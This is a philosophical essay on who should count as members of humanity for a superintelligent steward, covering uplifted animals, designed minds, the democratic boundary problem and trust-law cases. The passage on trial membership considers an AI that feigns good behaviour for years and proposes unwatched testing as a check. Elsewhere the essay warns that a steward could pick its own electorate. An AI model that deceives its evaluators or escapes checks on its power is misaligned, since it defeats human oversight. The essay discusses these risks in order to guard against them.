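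Dvorsky (2006) argues in *All Together Now* that people will owe uplift to apes and other highly intelligent animals once it becomes possible. He borrows a thought experiment from the political philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their class, talents and intelligence. Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, in case it turned out to be theirs. Dvorsky's version also hides their species. He thinks someone who might turn out to be an ape in an advanced human civilisation would want uplift to be available, and concludes that denying it to those who lost the "species lottery" is unfair.

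Apes can't consent to uplift, so Dvorsky infers their consent from the same thought experiment. But the ape in it chooses as a free and rational agent, which is what uplift is supposed to make it, so its choice may show only what reasoning creatures prefer. A cautious chooser could also opt to protect forests and ban cages, which would help apes with far less risk. Dvorsky replies that apes would still lack what they need to take part in society, but that is a loss to Sela only if taking part would be good for her as she is now.

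He also suggests uplifting a few individuals, who could report whether the change was desirable. Like anyone with edited desires, they would judge by their new standards, so their approval would prove little. Regret would be better evidence, because those standards would bias them toward approval.

In *Should we enhance animals?*, Chan argues that if enhancing humans can be a moral obligation, so can enhancing animals. Suppose a human baby will be born with the intelligence of a chimpanzee unless it receives a safe treatment. Most people would want the parents to use the treatment, and anyone who would refuse it to a chimpanzee has to explain why the two cases differ. But someone who thinks nobody has a duty to enhance humans can accept the comparison without accepting a duty to enhance animals.

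### Human standards

Hauskeller (2018), in *Do animals have a bad life?*, explains the difference by arguing that even if some things are objectively good, each kind of animal has its own goods, determined by its nature. On this view, the baby misses something that is good for humans, while a chimpanzee that never reads a novel misses nothing. If so, we have no duty to uplift animals on the ground that their lives must be worse than ours.

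The case of Nim, a chimpanzee whom researchers raised among people, gives the objection some force. Futurismic quotes James Marsh, who directed a film about Nim, as saying that people blighted the chimpanzee's life by projecting human qualities on to him. But this is one director's judgement of one animal, and Nim's brain was not uplifted. Dvorsky answers the general objection by saying that uplift aims to improve functioning and health, and that its standard is intelligence, not humanity. Hauskeller could object to that standard too, since intelligence matters far more to a human way of life than to many others.

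Hauskeller's argument is a good reason not to uplift Sela, but it doesn't give the steward a reason to turn Kito away. The uplift changed Kito's nature and so changed what is good for him. He may now need books and conversation as much as Ruth does. Excluding him because nobody should have uplifted him would punish him for what others did. It would also create a class of clever animals with no protection. Dvorsky warns that people might design animals to do dangerous or degrading work without being able to mind it. He wants the law to recognise such animals as persons, partly to prevent this.

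### How much human DNA, and how much upbringing

One might admit an uplifted animal once it had enough human DNA. If the test is resemblance, the threshold would have to be extremely high, because by Dvorsky's figure great apes already share nearly 98 per cent of their genome with us, and a lower threshold would admit Sela and every wild chimpanzee. If the test counts only DNA that people inserted, hardly any animal would pass. If a clinic gave Kito one gene copied from Ruth's cells, for example, that would be about one gene in 20,000, a smaller share than a mitochondrial donor contributes, and on a fractional count of ancestry he would have almost no membership.

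The amount of DNA is also a poor guide to its effect. Tajima and colleagues altered the calls of mice by changing a single amino acid. Six of the 650,058 human sequences in the database they searched lack the modern variant of that amino acid, but the people those sequences came from are no less human.

Upbringing is no easier to measure. Dvorsky describes eight bonobos that moved in 2005 into an 18-room house in Iowa, with a kitchen, musical instruments and a camera for checking visitors at the door. They communicated through touch screens with more than 250 symbols, and one answered questions about as well as a three-year-old. The psychologist Thomas Suddendorf doubted that they could go much further, because they did not grasp syntax or think about the past and future. Giving an animal human cells might also achieve little without a human childhood. *What's Wrong with Human/Nonhuman Chimera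 Research?* points out that a fully human infant needs several years of care to develop human self-consciousness.

Brain and upbringing may both be necessary for a mind like Kito's, but neither makes a good threshold for membership. A steward that required a human upbringing would exclude a human child whom everyone had neglected, and a steward that treated such an upbringing as sufficient would admit the bonobos and perhaps some parrots. Under descent by making, a better test is whether the abilities that matter for membership exist because of human work. Dachshunds would fail this test because breeders shortened their legs but didn't give them the ability to weigh a promise or understand a vote. Kito would pass if people gave him those abilities, regardless of how many genes they used.

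### What Kito's relatives gain

Sela gains no membership from her brother's treatment, because descent runs from parents to children, not between siblings. The steward already owes her concern. She might gain indirectly, because Kito's wishes would now influence the steward, and he may want it to protect the sanctuary. But his ability to speak doesn't make him the other chimpanzees' representative. He might have lost interest in them, or want to uplift them all despite every sign that they are content.

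Her brother's new standing could also change how people see Sela. *A framework for the ethical assessment of chimeric animal research* discusses Robert and Baylis's worry that part-human animals would bring "inexorable moral confusion" into our relations with animals. Some of that confusion might help Sela if people began to ask why her brother could vote while other members of her species lived in cages.

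Kito's children are a harder problem. His gene therapy and implants came after birth and would not normally alter his sperm, so his children with an untreated chimpanzee would be ordinary chimpanzees. If they counted because their father did, membership would spread through the species as a single migrant's ancestry spreads through Ruth's town. After enough generations, every chimpanzee might belong to humanity without having changed. The steward could admit only those of Kito's children who had his abilities, but it does not test Tomas's children in this way. It could instead treat Kito's membership as personal, so that his children would have to be admitted separately.

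### If Juno belongs, why not Kito?

If the steward admits Juno because Ruth made it, one reason to refuse Kito is that people shaped less of him. Everything Juno knows came from human books and from Ruth, while evolution gave Kito his body, his emotions and much of his temperament. But human parents don't design their children's emotions either, and Kito inherited many of his from ancestors he shares with Ruth. That shared inheritance should reassure someone who wants members to resemble humans.

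Another reason to treat Kito differently from Juno is that he already belongs to a chimpanzee lineage, with a mother and a sister, while Juno has no other family. This would matter if nobody could belong to two groups at once, but people can hold two nationalities, and an adopted child may keep in touch with her first family.

Kito also has two advantages over Juno. First, he almost certainly feels things, because his brain is built much like ours and he showed pain and fear before anyone altered it, whereas Juno may feel nothing. Second, he can't copy himself, and a chimpanzee takes years to raise one infant, so giving Kito a vote would threaten the founders' control far less than giving one to a mind that can fill a data centre with duplicates.

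A steward that treats being made by people as enough to admit Juno therefore has no good reason to refuse Kito, unless it decides that altering a mind is not making one. It could, however, admit Kito and still make Juno wait, because Kito reproduces slowly and can certainly feel. To admit Juno and exclude Kito, it would have to prefer minds that began as human designs to minds that began as animals. The founders might find that preference hard to defend, because they began as animals themselves.

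## Who may admit new members, and how the rules can be combined

The founders could put the cases of Juno and Kito to a vote. Suppose Ruth's town does this for designed minds. It has 900 human residents and 1,100 designed ones. Of the humans, 600 oppose admitting designed minds to the steward's constituency and 300 support it, while every designed mind supports it. If only the humans vote, the proposal fails by 600 to 300. If all the residents vote, it passes by 1,400 to 600. A second vote on who should have voted would not help, because each electorate would choose itself as the one entitled to vote.

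### The boundary problem

Political theorists call this the boundary problem. The lawyer Ivor Jennings described it in 1956, writing that "the people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people". Frederick Whelan named it in a 1983 paper, which Arrhenius quotes and disputes in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*.

Whelan examines the suggestion that everyone affected by a decision should take part in making it. Before they can vote, somebody has to decide who is affected. If that decision must also be democratic, the people it affects should vote on it, and somebody first has to decide who they are. Whelan calls this "a regression from which no procedural escape is possible". He concludes that democracy can't settle who makes up the self-governing group, because a democratic vote can't take place until the group is defined. He hopes that admitting this will moderate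 the claims people make for democracy.

If Whelan is right, an instruction to do whatever humanity votes for is incomplete until someone specifies who the voters are. In Ruth's town, the result depends on who is included.

Sometimes a proposal wins under every list of voters that anyone takes seriously. Arrhenius discusses Northern Ireland, where a Unionist and an Irish nationalist could be sincere democrats and disagree about who should vote on the territory's future. The Good Friday Agreement went to referendums in Northern Ireland and the Republic, while the British government represented Great Britain. An estimated 96 per cent of Northern Ireland's Catholics and 52 per cent of its Protestants supported it, so neither community could complain that the other had outvoted it.

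A steward could similarly ask for separate majorities among existing members and among those who would join. This favours existing members, since the humans in Ruth's town could still block the designed minds from joining. But it would stop the humans from forcing membership on minds that did not want it, which a vote of existing members alone would allow.

### A say for everyone affected

The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), defends the suggestion Whelan rejects. He holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Since nobody knows in advance which options will reach the agenda or which will win, he would count everyone a decision could possibly affect. Taken to its limit, this gives nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything.

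Goodin thinks it does little harm to include people with nothing at stake, because they would vote at random and cancel each other out. If eight billion people voted by coin toss, the margin would typically be about 90,000 votes, or a thousandth of 1 per cent. But this assumes that they vote independently. Eight billion fresh copies of one upload would all make the same arbitrary choice, so a steward could not assume that including voters with no stake does little harm.

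Arrhenius also defends the principle, but as an ideal for judging institutions rather than a procedure for running them. His example is Barsebäck, a nuclear plant on Sweden's south coast, less than 40 kilometres from Copenhagen. Swedes controlled its location, upkeep and closure through their parliament, although Danes might have borne most of the harm from a serious accident. The ideal explains why this was undemocratic, even if nobody could organise a new electorate for every decision about the plant.

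He answers the regress by denying that a vote has to settle who is affected. To find out, we need a theory of which effects matter and evidence about what each option would do. As a comparison, he points out that utilitarians, who hold that we should maximise well-being, have never claimed that the right definition of well-being is whichever one would maximise it. He concedes that reasonable people will disagree about which effects should count, and that a vote on that question should ideally include everyone.

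This answer has one advantage. As a very capable AI, the steward could estimate the effects of a decision far better than an election office could. But it also lets the steward choose its own electorate. A steward that wanted to flood a valley could conclude that the people who objected were hardly affected. Someone else would need the power to check its estimates and overrule them.

### Stakes, and beings who do not exist yet

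David Miller, another political theorist, objects that the principle is circular. Suppose one policy benefits group X by 10 units and harms group Y by 10, while another benefits X by 5 and doesn't affect Y. Miller says we can't tell whether Y should vote until we know which policy will win. Arrhenius replies that Y's stake is the difference between the two outcomes for Y, which is 10 whichever policy wins, so Y belongs in the electorate from the start.

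The reply does not work for beings who would exist under only one of the options. If the town is deciding whether Juno may make a thousand children, the children would have no level of welfare if nobody made them. If the steward counts non-existence as zero welfare, the possible children have a large stake, and their supposed wish to exist could outvote the town. If the steward gives them no stake, nobody speaks for them when a company proposes to create them to work in a mine. A reasonable compromise is to give possible beings a stake in how others will treat them if they exist, but not in whether they exist.

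Some defenders of the principle also want influence to be proportional to stakes. This is attractive among humans because it gives people next to a power station more say than people a thousand miles away. It would be dangerous if a steward that serves super-beneficiaries followed this rule, because a mind that could gain a thousand times as much as Ruth from a decision would have a thousand times her influence over it.

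Arrhenius softens this by allowing forms of influence other than a vote. Robert Nozick had objected to the principle with the case of four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice greatly affects all five of them, yet nobody thinks they should vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius agrees, and says the principle can give her a veto while the suitors may only plead their case. He would also ignore some effects, so a neighbour who is disgusted by Ruth's affection for Juno would get no say in it.

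Nozick's other example is Thidwick, a moose in a children's book who has other animals living in his antlers and wants to cross a lake to find better food. Nozick finds it absurd that the animals should decide where he goes. Arrhenius replies that they might deserve a veto if they were mentally competent and the crossing would kill them, while Thidwick would gain only better food. For the same reason, the ore-sorters on the Moon would deserve a veto over the mine, but this wouldn't give them a vote on anything else.

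A rival to the principle of counting everyone affected gives a say to everyone the laws bind. If a steward governs everywhere, its laws bind every designed mind, whoever made it, so the two principles give much the same answer. Even for present states, the second principle isn't clearly narrower. Arrhenius points out that someone in Sweden who has never left home can be prosecuted if she travels to South Africa and breaks its law, so in one sense South African law already binds her.

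People who value democracy because it tends to find the right answer need neither principle. Arrhenius says they should include voters who are likely to do better than chance. A steward using that test might admit Juno before Ruth.

### Who draws the first line

Somebody therefore has to choose the first members without a vote by the right people. Arbital draws the line at everyone alive at the start, which people can agree on without negotiating. The rule for admissions determines how a later generation can change that line, so it deserves more care than the first list.

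Founders should settle the admission rule before anyone knows who will gain from it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that people cannot leave every hard problem to a future superintelligence, because some agreements, such as those to share power, may be possible only before one exists. It lists the rights of digital beings among the questions that need early work. Bostrom and Shulman warn against making too many permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them. Founders can follow both pieces of advice by fixing how admission works and leaving open who will be admitted.

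### How trusts provide for people not yet born

Lawyers have long written rules for beneficiaries who do not yet exist. Someone who leaves property in trust for "my descendants" names a class instead of listing people, and the trustees work out who belongs as payments fall due. The class stays open while new members can still join, but it has to close at some point so that the trustees can pay out what remains.

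The meaning of "descendants" can change while a trust is running. In 1962 the New York court in *In re the Estate of Dunham* repeated the view that "issue" and "descendants" have a "biological flavor" and don't ordinarily include adopted children. It cited an earlier case in which judges refused to include them even though the woman who set up the trust swore that she had meant to. Three years later New York's highest court sided with adopted children.

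*Matter of Martin B* (2007) concerned children conceived from frozen sperm after their father's death. Martin B. signed seven trusts in 1969. His son James, who had cancer, froze some sperm and left it under the control of his wife, Nancy. James died in January 2001 and Martin six months later. Nancy then had two sons by IVF, in 2004 and 2006, and the trustees needed to know whether they could pay them. The Surrogate's Court, New York County, ruled that both boys were "issue" and "descendants". Although Martin could not have imagined such children in 1969, he had wanted his sons' families to share equally, and James had consented to the use of his sperm. The judge reasoned that the law should recognize a child as a person's own if that person does.

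The judge reviewed the stricter terms that other places set. Louisiana required the father's written consent and a birth within three years of his death. California required written consent and conception within two years. James's elder son was born three years and nine months after his father died, so he would have missed both deadlines. New York later passed a statute that recognises such heirs only under very specific conditions, as the lawyer Jonathan Rikoon explains.

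A child can also be a descendant for one purpose and not for another. New York law at the time excluded children conceived after a parent's death from that parent's own estate, so James's sons could take from their grandfather's trust even when they could not automatically inherit from their father. In *Astrue v. Capato* (2012), the US Supreme Court considered twins conceived from a dead man's frozen sperm and born eighteen months after his death. Nobody disputed that the twins were his, but the Court held that they could draw Social Security survivors' benefits only if they could have inherited from him under his home state's rules for people who leave no will. His home state was Florida, whose rules excluded them.

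### Adults adopted to gain a share

An open class also tempts people to add members. Amelia Minary's 1932 will left a trust for her husband and sons, and after their deaths for her surviving heirs. Her son Alfred married Myra in 1934. According to Quimbee's summary of the case, *Minary v. Citizens Fidelity Bank & Trust Co*, he adopted her in 1959 so that she would count as an heir. He died childless four years later.

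The Court of Appeals of Kentucky, then the state's highest court, had earlier allowed a wife to inherit through adoption by her husband, but it refused to do so in *Minary v. Citizens Fidelity & Trust Company* (1967). A later Kentucky decision, *Harper v. Martin*, describes the ruling as holding that adopting an adult solely to make that person an heir under a known will is a subterfuge that cheats the rightful heirs. Alfred and Myra had been married for 25 years when he adopted her, so the court did not need to consider their relationship a sham.

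The refusal also extends to the adopted person's children. Dudley Pennington was 74 when his wife, aged 71, adopted him. He later argued that if he could not inherit as a child, his son from an earlier marriage could inherit as a grandchild. In *Pennington v. Citizens Fidelity Bank and Trust Co* (1965), the Court of Appeals of Kentucky found this argument completely without merit, because the son could be a grandchild only if Pennington was a child.

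The largest sums were at stake in *Otto v. Gore* (2012), a Delaware Supreme Court case about the family that makes Gore-Tex. Bill and Vieve Gore put stock equivalent to 7,000 company shares in trust for their grandchildren. They wanted every grandchild to end up with the same number of shares, counting the 3,900 that each of their five children could already pass on. With 19 grandchildren, the formula, as the court sets it out, gave a target of about 1,395 shares each.

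Their daughter Susan had three sons. Each could expect 1,300 shares from her and so needed only about 95 from the trust. She then adopted her former husband. Counting him as a twentieth grandchild would lower the target to 1,325 shares each. Susan's own shares would give each of her four children 975, and the trust would owe each of them the remaining 350. The adoption would have raised her branch's share of the trust from about 285 shares to 1,400.

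Susan secretly adopted her ex-husband in 2003, when he was 65, according to Ballotpedia's *Delaware Supreme Court rules heiress cannot adopt ex-husband to increase inheritance claim*. He first said he wanted the adoption only to benefit their children, then decided to keep the money for himself. The court ruled that he was not a grandchild under the trust. It took the secrecy as evidence that Susan and her sons knew they were acting against her mother's intentions.

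### What carries over to made minds

The courts' test of purpose would help a steward with the simplest frauds. If, a month before an election, a company made a million minds and programmed them to support its candidate, the steward could ask whether anyone would have made them if they brought no votes. Secrecy would be a warning sign too. But motives are often mixed, as when Ruth loves Juno and also wants an ally on the council. An AI sponsor might also be very good at giving innocent reasons.

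Removing the incentive to add members is more reliable than judging why someone added them. The Gore formula rewarded Susan for adding a family member because it was designed to make every grandchild equal. Under a trust that gives each branch of the family a fixed share, as many do, the adoption would only have taken money from her own sons. A steward could treat votes similarly, by having a new mind share its maker's vote for its first decades. Ruth would then gain no extra vote by making Juno, so her only reason to do so would be that she wanted Juno.

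Consent is a less suitable requirement for copied minds. Courts ask whether James agreed to become a father because he and the relatives who would share with the child might otherwise bear an unfair burden. A designer can refuse to let anyone copy her work, but a stolen copy that becomes conscious and suffers still needs help. Her refusal should prevent the copy from claiming her property or vote, but it should not affect what the steward owes the copy as a being that can suffer.

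The rule against Pennington's son makes sense for money, but much less sense over centuries. If a mind joined by fraud in the year 100 and had a million descendants by the year 600, the rule would require the steward to expel a million people who had cheated nobody. In Louisiana, people who stood to lose by a child's paternity had only one year from the birth to challenge it. A longer limit of the same kind, perhaps one generation, would let the steward undo recent frauds and leave old ones alone.

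Closing the class would be much harder. In the Martin B. case, someone swore that the laboratory had destroyed the rest of James's sperm, so he could have no more children. No one could give the same assurance about a file that might exist on any computer. The steward would also have to keep its class open for as long as people had children, whereas a trust pays out and ends.

Trust beneficiaries usually receive money without giving the trustees orders, so adding a beneficiary reduces the others' shares without changing who controls the trust. Trustees can also ask a court who qualifies, as Martin B.'s trustees did even though they had discretion to pay his descendants. A guardian ad litem, whom a court appoints to represent people who can't speak for themselves, also appeared in the case. A steward would need both a court it doesn't control and an advocate for those who might be left out.

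### All the rules, any rule, or most of them

Instead of choosing one rule, the designers could combine all five: biological descent, descent by making, continuity of mind, likeness of values and moral status.

If a member has to satisfy every rule, Tomas fails because his memories don't lead back to a founder, and everyone born after the founders fails for the same reason. Brother Anselm, the monk with unusual values, fails even though he is a founder. Only founders with conventional values would qualify, and the constituency would not outlast them.

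If satisfying any one rule is enough, the loosest rule decides every case. Moral status would admit Sela and every squirrel, and descent by making would admit thermostats. Nobody who meets one rule would be wrongly excluded for failing another, but nothing would stop a company from making voters.

Requiring any three of the five gives more sensible results. Assume that ordinary parents count as making their children.

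| Being | Rules satisfied | In if three are needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Tomas | descent, making, values, moral status | yes |
| Descendants under the sea with alien values | descent, making, moral status | yes |
| Ruth's upload, if conscious | making, continuity, values, moral status | yes |
| Kito | making, values, moral status | yes |
| Juno | making, values, and moral status if it can suffer or has aims | possibly |
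| The ore-sorters | making, moral status | no |
| Friendly aliens | values, moral status | no |
| The steward | making, values, and moral status if it has aims | possibly |

Counting gives Juno and the steward the same score, though any designer would want to treat them differently. It also inflates the score of biological children, who pass two rules by having one set of parents. As with the questionnaire about values, the result depends on which rules are on the list. If the designers added a sixth rule, such as having grown up in a human family, Juno could pass without moral status, and so could a machine that felt nothing.

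A more principled combination requires both some kind of kinship and moral status, as Greaves and MacAskill's definition does. This excludes thermostats, unfeeling machines and aliens. It would still admit a billion conscious minds made to vote the same way, because a test applied to each mind separately can't limit how many are admitted or how much power they hold together.

### Sponsors

A member could instead bring in a newcomer by sponsoring it, as parents bring a child into a family by adopting it. Ruth could sponsor Juno and Kito, and the founders would not need to agree on whether either was a descendant. Nobody knows the ore-sorters, so they would have no sponsor. Sponsorship could therefore be a way into full membership, but not a condition for getting help.

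Sponsorship can also increase membership very fast. If 1,000 conspirators each sponsor one newcomer a year, and every newcomer does the same from the following year, their number doubles annually and reaches 8.4 billion after 23 years. They then outnumber the other 8 billion members, if nobody else sponsors anyone. If each member may sponsor only one newcomer in a lifetime, and a newcomer must wait twenty years before doing so, the conspirators add only 1,000 members every twenty years.

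The sponsor should also take on duties. Bostrom and Shulman hold that people should prefer to create minds whose wishes don't strongly conflict with those of existing minds, and that an AI able to judge its own creation should be likely to approve of it. If the sponsor is also the maker, a steward could require them to show that the mind meets both conditions before it is switched on. The case of Susan Gore's former husband shows why the steward should not rely on the newcomer staying grateful.

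Minds may do as their sponsors tell them for fear of losing support. So a sponsor should be able to support a mind's admission but not revoke its membership. Once Juno is a member, Ruth should have no more power to withdraw its membership than she has to withdraw Tomas's.

### Members on trial

Children have a form of provisional membership. They receive care from birth, adults listen to them more as they grow, and they vote at about eighteen. The steward could treat new kinds of mind the same way and watch how they behave while their membership is provisional.

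An AI that means harm can behave well for eighteen years, especially if it is patient or runs so slowly that the wait seems short to it. The trial is still useful if the steward uses it to investigate, for example by examining how the mind works, testing it when it doesn't know that anyone is watching, and checking whether supposedly separate newcomers are copies of one another.

Existing members will be tempted to extend the trial forever, because each new voter dilutes their influence. The rule could make membership automatic after a fixed period unless an objector proves to an independent court that the newcomer is fraudulent or dangerous. For a large group from a single maker, the steward could stagger the admission dates so that new voters from all sources made up no more than, say, 1 per cent of the electorate at any election.

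### Which mistake is worse

However the rules are combined, the steward will sometimes be unsure whether a being qualifies. Let p be the chance that it does, E the harm of wrongly excluding it and A the harm of wrongly admitting it. Admitting the being has the lower expected harm when p × E is greater than (1 − p) × A, that is, when p is greater than A / (A + E).

In deciding which beings deserve concern, wrongly excluding one (E) is usually much worse than wrongly including one (A). If ignoring a being in pain is 99 times as bad as taking unnecessary trouble over a machine that feels nothing, the steward should protect anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of feeling pain. This threshold applies to protections that require little, such as not torturing the being. It rises for protections that use more resources, such as sharing food or electricity with trillions of beings that might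 feel nothing.

When the steward decides whom to consult, its two possible errors may be roughly equal in harm. It could ignore a real person's wishes and plan a future that she would reject, or it could mistake a machine's empty outputs for wishes and distort the plans of everyone else. A threshold near one half would be reasonable when the group is small.

Authority is different again because the harm depends on how many newcomers arrive together. One impostor among 8 billion voters changes almost nothing, so Kito shouldn't have to prove his case beyond doubt. Nine billion impostors would control the steward. If that is 19 times as bad as making nine billion genuine people wait, the steward should be more than 95 per cent sure the newcomers are genuine before giving them votes.

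Some of these harms are also easier to repair than others. A genuine person who waited twenty years for a vote can still be given the vote, an apology and some compensation, but a majority of impostors can vote down every attempt to remove them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving the states of early AIs so that they can receive benefits later, when strict safety measures are no longer necessary. That makes a cautious delay more defensible for software, though a mind paused for a century may wake to find its friends dead. Kito can't be paused, and twenty years is a large part of a chimpanzee's life, so his trial should be shorter than Juno's.

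But a being without authority depends on others to notice when the steward is wrong about the rest. The ore-sorters spent a century in pain partly because nobody had to listen to them. Anyone the steward excludes from voting should at least be able to complain to the independent court, and the advocate should be able to complain on behalf of those who can't.

### Different tests for different roles

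The steward can therefore ask a different question for each role. To decide whether a being is owed concern, it asks only whether the being might matter morally, whatever its ancestry. To decide whether to consult a being, it asks whether the being has wishes and whether it is a descendant, a continuing founder or someone whose life the steward governs. The ore-sorters' wishes count on matters that affect them, while Tomas's also count in deciding what humanity should become. Consultation can even extend to the dead. Bostrom and Shulman think it very plausible that past generations should get at least some consideration, perhaps more than 1 per cent of humanity's total allocation, for example by having their wishes carried out.

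For authority, the steward should require kinship (by birth, continuity or sponsorship) and the ability to understand the decision, and it should limit how many voters can come from one source. The steward should be ineligible however well it meets these criteria, because an agent that can instruct itself is accountable to nobody. It should also have no vote on admissions, though it could supply the evidence.

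If the roles are separated, some beings may be treated kindly but have no power for a very long time. People who kept others from voting have often claimed to look after their interests, and have often failed to do so. A fixed end date for each trial removes some of this danger. The founders would also have to accept that keeping to those dates could one day make them a minority.

The table applies the five rules to seven kinds of being. The last column is based on the assumption that the steward accepts sponsors, trial periods and limits on the number of new voters. In that column, doubtful answers are treated with as much caution as each role needs.

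| Being | Biological descent | Descent by making | Continuity of mind | Likeness of values | Moral status | Roles these verdicts would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited child | yes | yes | no | probably, once grown | yes | concern from birth, consultation as the child grows, authority as an adult |
| Heavily altered adult who was a founder | yes | yes, as a founder | yes, if no change broke the chain | may fail | yes | all three, with authority suspended if someone else forced the changes |
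| Upload of a founder | only if the upload is still the founder | yes | yes by the psychological test, no if a person is an organism | yes at first | if conscious | concern and consultation, and authority through the founder's existing vote |
| Diverged copies of an upload | as for the upload | yes | yes, each with the original | may differ from copy to copy | each one, if conscious | concern and consultation for each, one shared vote at first, and separate votes later within a quota |
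| Human merged with an AI | only while her living body is part of it | yes | only while her wishes still make a difference | depends on the combined mind | if any part can suffer or has aims | concern for whatever can suffer, and consultation and one vote while she can object and leave |
| Designed AI | no | yes | no | yes, if within the limit | only if it can suffer or has aims | cheap precautions now, consultation if it has wishes, authority after sponsorship and a trial |
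| Uplifted animal | no | yes, if altering a mind counts as making it | no | probably | yes | concern and consultation now, and a personal vote after a short trial |
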